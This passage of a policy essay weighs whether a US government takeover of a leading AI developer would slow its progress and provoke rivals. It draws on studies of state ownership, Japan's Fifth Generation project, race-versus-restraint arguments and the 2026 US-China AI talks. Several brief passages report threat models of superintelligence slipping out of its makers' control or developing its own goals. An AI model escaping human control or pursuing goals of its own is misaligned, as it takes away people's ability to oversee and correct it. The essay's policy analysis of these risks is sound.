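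How quickly a company improves matters more in AI than how profitable it is. *Productivity Growth and Firm Ownership* (1994), by Isaac Ehrlich and colleagues, measured productivity growth at 23 international airlines between 1973 and 1983. It estimated that moving from full state ownership to full private ownership would eventually raise that growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. Selling only part of a company had little effect.

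That difference is small in absolute terms but large compared with how fast productivity usually grows. An airline that would otherwise improve by 6% a year would lose 30% of that growth if it slowed by 1.8 points. If the leading AI developer also slowed by 30%, the simple model would put the American lead after a year at 4.6 months instead of seven months. The leader would lose 3.6 months of progress, but the follower would also lose 1.2 months because it would have less to learn from the leader. Nobody knows whether the proportion carries over from airlines to AI.

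Competition can reduce the difference in productivity between state-owned and private firms. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared Canada's two large railways, one state-owned and one private, in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment* (1980). The state railway had been less productive in the 1950s but caught up once regulators let the two compete more freely. If the American government took over one AI developer and left the others private, that developer would still face some competitive pressure, provided the government did not protect it.

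The largest body of recent evidence comes from China. In *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song studied industrial firms from 1998 to 2007, when the government closed or sold many small state companies and reorganised the large ones. The surviving state firms caught up with private firms in output per worker, and their overall productivity grew faster, but they still got much less output from their capital. Closing the worst companies raised the average, so these gains do not show that state ownership itself helped.

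Research on Chinese patents gives mixed results. Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu (2017) found that state firms patented more after privatisation, especially in cities where courts protected inventions well. Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang, in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"* (2017), found that state firms received more subsidies than private firms but produced fewer patents for a given increase in research spending. Suk Bong Choi, Soo Hee Lee and Christopher Williams (2011) studied 548 listed Chinese companies and found that state ownership was associated with more patents after a delay.

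Patents are a poor measure of progress at the frontier, because managers of state companies can please officials by filing many minor ones and AI developers keep many of their best methods secret. The safest conclusion from these studies is that full state ownership usually slows a company down, and that how much depends on competition and on how much officials interfere. Interference is common, according to reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The R Street Institute quotes their description of "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference" in state-owned companies.

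### Does the state innovate better as an investor?

Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments do much more than correct market failures. American public agencies funded early work on the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri, all of which Apple later used in the iPhone. Mazzucato says that private investors tend to invest after the state has taken the greatest risks, and that the public then gets too little of the profit.

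Two American loans illustrate the complaint. The Energy Department guaranteed $535 million for Solyndra, a maker of solar panels that went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to the electric-car company Tesla, which repaid the money early. Taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra but received only interest from Tesla. Mazzucato argues that the government should have taken shares in Tesla, because their later rise in value would have covered the loss on Solyndra many times over.

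Critics, including Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), reply that the officials who funded these technologies were not planning an iPhone, and that companies might have developed many of them anyway. Mazzucato's history shows that public money contributed, but it cannot show how much later the inventions would have come without it. The early internet would probably have come years later, because no company at the time saw a profit in an open network.

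Mazzucato's argument, even if entirely right, supports funding innovation and sharing the returns, which a government can do without controlling a company. A public investor can back several competing teams and stop funding those that fail. The US government's potential loss on Solyndra was limited to the loan it had guaranteed, but the French state, as Bull's owner, had to choose between putting in more money and letting its own company collapse.

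Funding also adds money to research, while buying an existing company mostly pays its shareholders. If the US government bought OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation, it would pay the owners $852 billion without funding any additional chips or researchers. A government might still want control for safety or security, but Mazzucato's evidence would not show that control speeds up progress.

### Taking over a company that already leads

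The Soviet Union, France, Taiwan and the founders of Airbus were all trying to catch up, and none of them seized a company that led the world. Catching up is easier for officials to supervise because they can see what the leader sells, buy a licence or copy a design, and measure how far behind they are. A leader has to decide which untested idea to try next, and a committee that asks for evidence first will often reject the idea that would have worked. If just one American AI developer were state-owned, officials could at least compare it with its private competitors.

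Carl Zeiss in Jena was a world leader when East Germany nationalised it, but the American army had already removed many of its best people. Renault is a simpler example of nationalising a successful company, although it led only in France. The French government confiscated the carmaker in January 1945 because it had worked for the Germans. The government gave the new managers considerable commercial freedom, and they had to compete with Citroën and Peugeot. Renault's small 4CV became a bestseller, and the company grew into France's largest carmaker. It lost about 12 billion francs in 1984 and returned to majority private ownership only in 1996.

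Britain's takeover of Rolls-Royce also preserved a strong competitor. The company went bankrupt in 1971 because its new jet engine, the RB211, had cost far more to develop than expected. The government bought the aircraft-engine business and kept paying for development. The RB211 entered service the next year, and engines developed from it made Rolls-Royce one of the world's main suppliers of large jet engines. The case resembles Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail commercially, because the alternative to state ownership was possibly losing the work.

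Renault and Airbus had time to recover from a bad decision. Renault made the 4CV for 14 years, and Airbus has sold versions of its A320 since 1988. A government that owned an AI developer and took six months to approve a training run could miss a generation of models. It would need to let managers spend billions of dollars on experiments without asking first, which few governments have allowed any state company to do.

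A firm's freedom to make its own commercial decisions matters more than the size of the state's holding. Taiwan's government owned nearly half of TSMC when it opened, about the same share as Senator Sanders's bill would give the American public in each large AI company. But Taiwan left commercial decisions to Chang, whereas the bill would create a commission that could block such decisions. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake is close to what Taiwan holds in TSMC today, and a stake that small would probably do little to slow the company unless it came with special powers.

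## Would rival governments speed up?

A takeover could increase AI development abroad even if every American researcher, chip and customer stayed where they were. A foreign government that saw it as the start of a weapons programme might spend more on AI, give its own developers priority for chips and electricity, or order them to pool their work. Stalin accelerated the Soviet atomic bomb programme after Hiroshima, and the United States expanded its space programme after Sputnik, eventually launching Apollo.

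### The case for racing

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but did not propose taking over any company. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

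The Commission feared that China would build human-level AI first and shift the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the argument at greater length that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. He also argued that a democratic coalition would need a comfortable lead to be able to pause and make its systems safe.

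People who hold this view can accept that an American project would alarm Beijing and still argue that provoking it would do little harm, because China will pursue superintelligence anyway. But the Commission's report offered little evidence that China already had a crash programme, and if it had none, an American project might give it a reason to start one.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the leap in ability would have to be sudden, or rivals would keep up. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that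 can still retaliate is not defenceless.

On these assumptions, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but giant data centres are visible from satellites. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Rivals could also keep up by stealing the project's results, and preventing the theft would give them more reason to attack.

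Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden progress that made it so strong would leave them little time to develop controls. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

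One paper concludes that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In its example, both countries get 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

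That result depends heavily on assigning only 2 points to racing alone. If a government valued sole possession of superintelligence at 9 points, it would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10 points, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believed that American engineers could control the system, and that China would not dare attack, might well choose a value that high. The argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who already fear war or loss of control than to those who want to race because they fear neither.

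It also has little to do with ownership, because a private company close to superintelligence would threaten China as much as a government laboratory would. Katzke and Futerman think a country can pursue a general technological lead without a crash programme. If AI improves so gradually that no one gains a decisive advantage, a takeover might provoke extra spending but would hardly justify a war.

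Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon, reach a similar conclusion about state projects in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They rate a US national project as high-risk for war, loss of control and lasting tyranny, but low-risk for terrorist misuse, because one project is easier to guard than many. They rate the present system of lightly regulated companies as medium-risk for war. These ratings are judgements, but the difference in war risk is the one that matters for displacement, because it comes from how other countries would react.

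### How Washington and Beijing read each other

Beijing may already see American AI companies as part of the state. According to the Cairo Review's essay, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit military use of its AI. They drew the same lesson from reports that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. They could also point to a former agency head who joined OpenAI's board. The order that took Fable offline probably strengthened this impression, although American officials presented it as a safety measure.

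Many American analysts similarly assume that Chinese developers are effectively state-owned. The Cairo Review's essay found no evidence that these companies are deeply involved with the Chinese military, although American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping it. Each government's supervision of its own companies therefore looks like military preparation to the other, which gives both a reason to tighten control further.

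Company executives make this worse when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. They usually mean to argue for safety rules, but a Chinese official who thinks the companies and the government are closely linked may take the comparison as a statement of American intentions. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, rejects the comparison and fairly points out that his chips also run video games and medical scanners.

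If Beijing already assumes that leading American AI developers work for the US government, it would learn less from a formal takeover than Americans might expect, and its reaction could be correspondingly small. The announcement would still matter, because a rescue of a bankrupt company that kept its commercial customers would look very different from a classified project under the Pentagon.

### Why China steers its developers

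The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over its own, so it has less need to own them. Officials can withhold approval for a model, direct state firms to buy from a favoured developer, allocate computing power or tell managers what they want. Tiny shareholdings also give the state influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and received a seat on its board.

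The government could also lose by going further. Its AI developers depend on talented young engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, and the Cairo Review's essay warns that a seized laboratory could fall behind even with first claim on state computing power. This is essentially the displacement argument applied to China. The state builds what the essay calls a "strategic exoskeleton" around the developers instead of absorbing them. State-owned firms invest in data centres, and public bodies buy computing services and test models.

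The essay lists several events that might change Beijing's mind:

- A company becomes indispensable and resists guidance.
- A model causes a serious security or political incident.
- A crisis breaks out over Taiwan, or new sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
- The United States crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms with other priorities.
- Developers move too much of their computing or ownership offshore.

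An American takeover would not itself meet any of these conditions, but Chinese officials might take it as a sign that the United States was close to such a threshold. Even then, the essay predicts tighter licensing, compulsory access and closer Communist Party supervision before any seizure.

More money would not help much at first, because China is short of advanced chips. Pooling the chips it already has would help sooner. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had computing power equal to about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. With a quarter of that power, the training run of 10^27 operations described earlier would take about two months, compared with a year at Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia.

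In practice the chips are of different makes and sit in many places, so a combined run would be slower. The companies that gave up their chips would also have to drop their own projects, as would happen in an American merger of developers. Still, pooling chips might help one Chinese laboratory improve quickly, even if the country's total effort hardly rose. Since a country's lead depends on its best model, the American lead could shrink without any increase in the world's computing power.

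### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's "fifth generation" computer project is the clearest example of a state technology project that alarmed other countries, although it failed. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge, translate languages and understand speech. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo in 1982, and computer companies including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent it researchers.

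Kazuhiro Fuchi, the institute's director, bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. The researchers wanted a computer with about a thousand processors that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. By 1992 they had machines with hundreds of processors that reached the bottom of that range, but they had no computers that could converse or translate as promised in the early plans.

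Few customers wanted the machines. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper, and they ran software that people already used. The government had spent more than $400 million, and at the end it gave the project's software to anyone interested, including foreigners.

Other countries began to respond within about two years. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1982. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that they were about to lose the computer industry to Japan. Governments also launched their own programmes.

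| Programme | Began | Public money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | More than $400 million | Computers that reason |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | About $1 billion over a decade | Military AI, including a driverless vehicle, and faster computers |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | About £200 million, plus £150 million from industry | Chips, software and AI |
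| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 750 million ecus in its first phase, matched by industry | Chips, software and office systems |

At the exchange rates of the time, the three foreign governments' programmes cost taxpayers nearly $2 billion, more than four times what the Japanese government spent. Nobody had moved out of Japan, and the Japanese project had not yet produced anything that could threaten a competitor.

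Part of that $2 billion would have been spent anyway. Since about 1980, European officials and companies had been discussing the programme that became ESPRIT. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, shows that Robert Kahn, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency, already wanted a large computing programme for his own reasons. The agency then used the Japanese project to win money from Congress. Chinese officials and AI executives who already want more state support could use an American takeover in the same way.

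Foreigners took the Japanese plan seriously because Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips. An American government takeover of a leading AI company would be at least as credible. But the United States had plenty of spare capacity to respond with in 1981, whereas China in 2026 already treats AI as a national priority and is held back more by a shortage of chips than by a lack of enthusiasm.

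Higher spending did not guarantee faster progress. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme helped pay for advances in parallel computing, but it did not deliver the thinking machines its planners had described, and DARPA cut its AI work in the late 1980s. Using foreign budgets to measure how much AI development has moved abroad will therefore overstate the shift.

### Could state control make a slowdown possible?

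There is also an argument that a takeover could reduce AI development abroad. A government that controls its laboratories can promise another government to slow them down, and can keep that promise. Private companies would struggle to do this because each fears losing customers to the others, and competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law.

The simple model of a lead shows how much such a promise could matter. If a takeover cut the leader's speed by 30% and the follower, under an agreement, also cut its effort by 30%, the gap after a year would be about 5.8 months. It would be 4.6 months if only the leader slowed, and 3.4 if the follower raised its effort by 30% in response. With the agreement, the follower would make 9.6 months of progress instead of 12, and the displacement rate would be about −66%, twice as negative as without an agreement.

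But a government can keep such a promise without owning the companies. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles let Soviet inspectors continuously monitor a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. International inspectors also visit private chemical plants to check that they aren't making weapons. A licensing law, with monitoring of large data centres, could give an American president similar powers over AI developers.

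State control also makes it easier to cheat on a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme to make them, much of it hidden behind a state-owned civilian organisation. Katzke and Futerman count on whistleblowers, outside auditors and satellites to expose a forbidden AI project. A classified government laboratory would have fewer whistleblowers and outside auditors than a company with investors, foreign customers and employees who can resign and talk to journalists.

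Inspectors would also find it hard to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. Companies sell their most advanced models to ordinary businesses, and the same data centres can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what the chips were doing, which might reveal commercial or military secrets. The industry has developed differently from what Katzke and Futerman expected. They thought a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy, two conditions that have helped earlier arms agreements.

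### A project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would pay for and share frontier AI. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company builds the aircraft with money and parts from allied countries. Members would start with one large computing cluster in the United States and one trained model, then decide whether to pay for the next. If all went well, the partnership would eventually get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and private developers would join it or work on smaller models.

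That last step comes close to nationalising frontier development. The companies would keep their names and shareholders, but they could no longer train a leading model on their own. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely because of its cost and the legal resistance, and argues that companies would cooperate more willingly if they were allowed to profit.

Belfield ranks the partnership against private and purely national projects, with 1 as the best:

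| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgement and do not show how far apart the options are. But they place a national project last on both measures of how rivals would react, as Barnett and Scher's ratings do.

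The partnership would address several kinds of displacement. A British or Canadian researcher who left an American company to work at home would still be working within the partnership, and allied customers would be part-owners. The allies also have bargaining power, because Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips that no American project could do without. If Washington shut them out, they might support a European project instead.

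Belfield is less convincing on China, which the partnership would exclude. The plan aims for a lead so clear that members feel no pressure to rush. But on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, such a lead would frighten a rival into sabotage or war. Belfield replies that a president would find it hard to keep plans for a surprise attack secret with a dozen allies and several companies involved, and that the partnership could show China some of its risk assessments and test results.

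That might reassure Beijing somewhat, but Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and American security agencies to guard the site. This would look to Chinese officials much like an American project with foreign investors. The allies might also have doubts. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, and after the order of June 2026 the allies would want firm guarantees of access before paying for an American cluster.

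### The talks of late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering (The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*). Writing in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) quoted Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

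Chinese officials worry about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security had just published an essay on six main AI risks, including risks to the political regime. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

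After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but the Chinese record of the meeting gave little detail.

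An incident channel could keep a misunderstanding, such as one over an American takeover of an AI developer, from turning into a crisis. Washington could use it to explain that it was rescuing a bankrupt company, not starting a weapons project, though Beijing would have to believe the explanation. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI.

An actual slowdown is harder to agree on because a freeze would suit the country in the lead better than the one behind, especially if the leader also kept its chip controls. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, but resentment of the ratio grew, and Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s. China would probably want more chips in return for slowing down, and Amodei asked Washington in his essay to refuse to supply them.

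On 8 December a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor refused, according to Sina News' *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？外交部回应* (2026). She called for timely measures against loss of control and said China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations. That leaves room for negotiation, but there is no agreement yet to stop China from speeding up if the US government took over a developer now.
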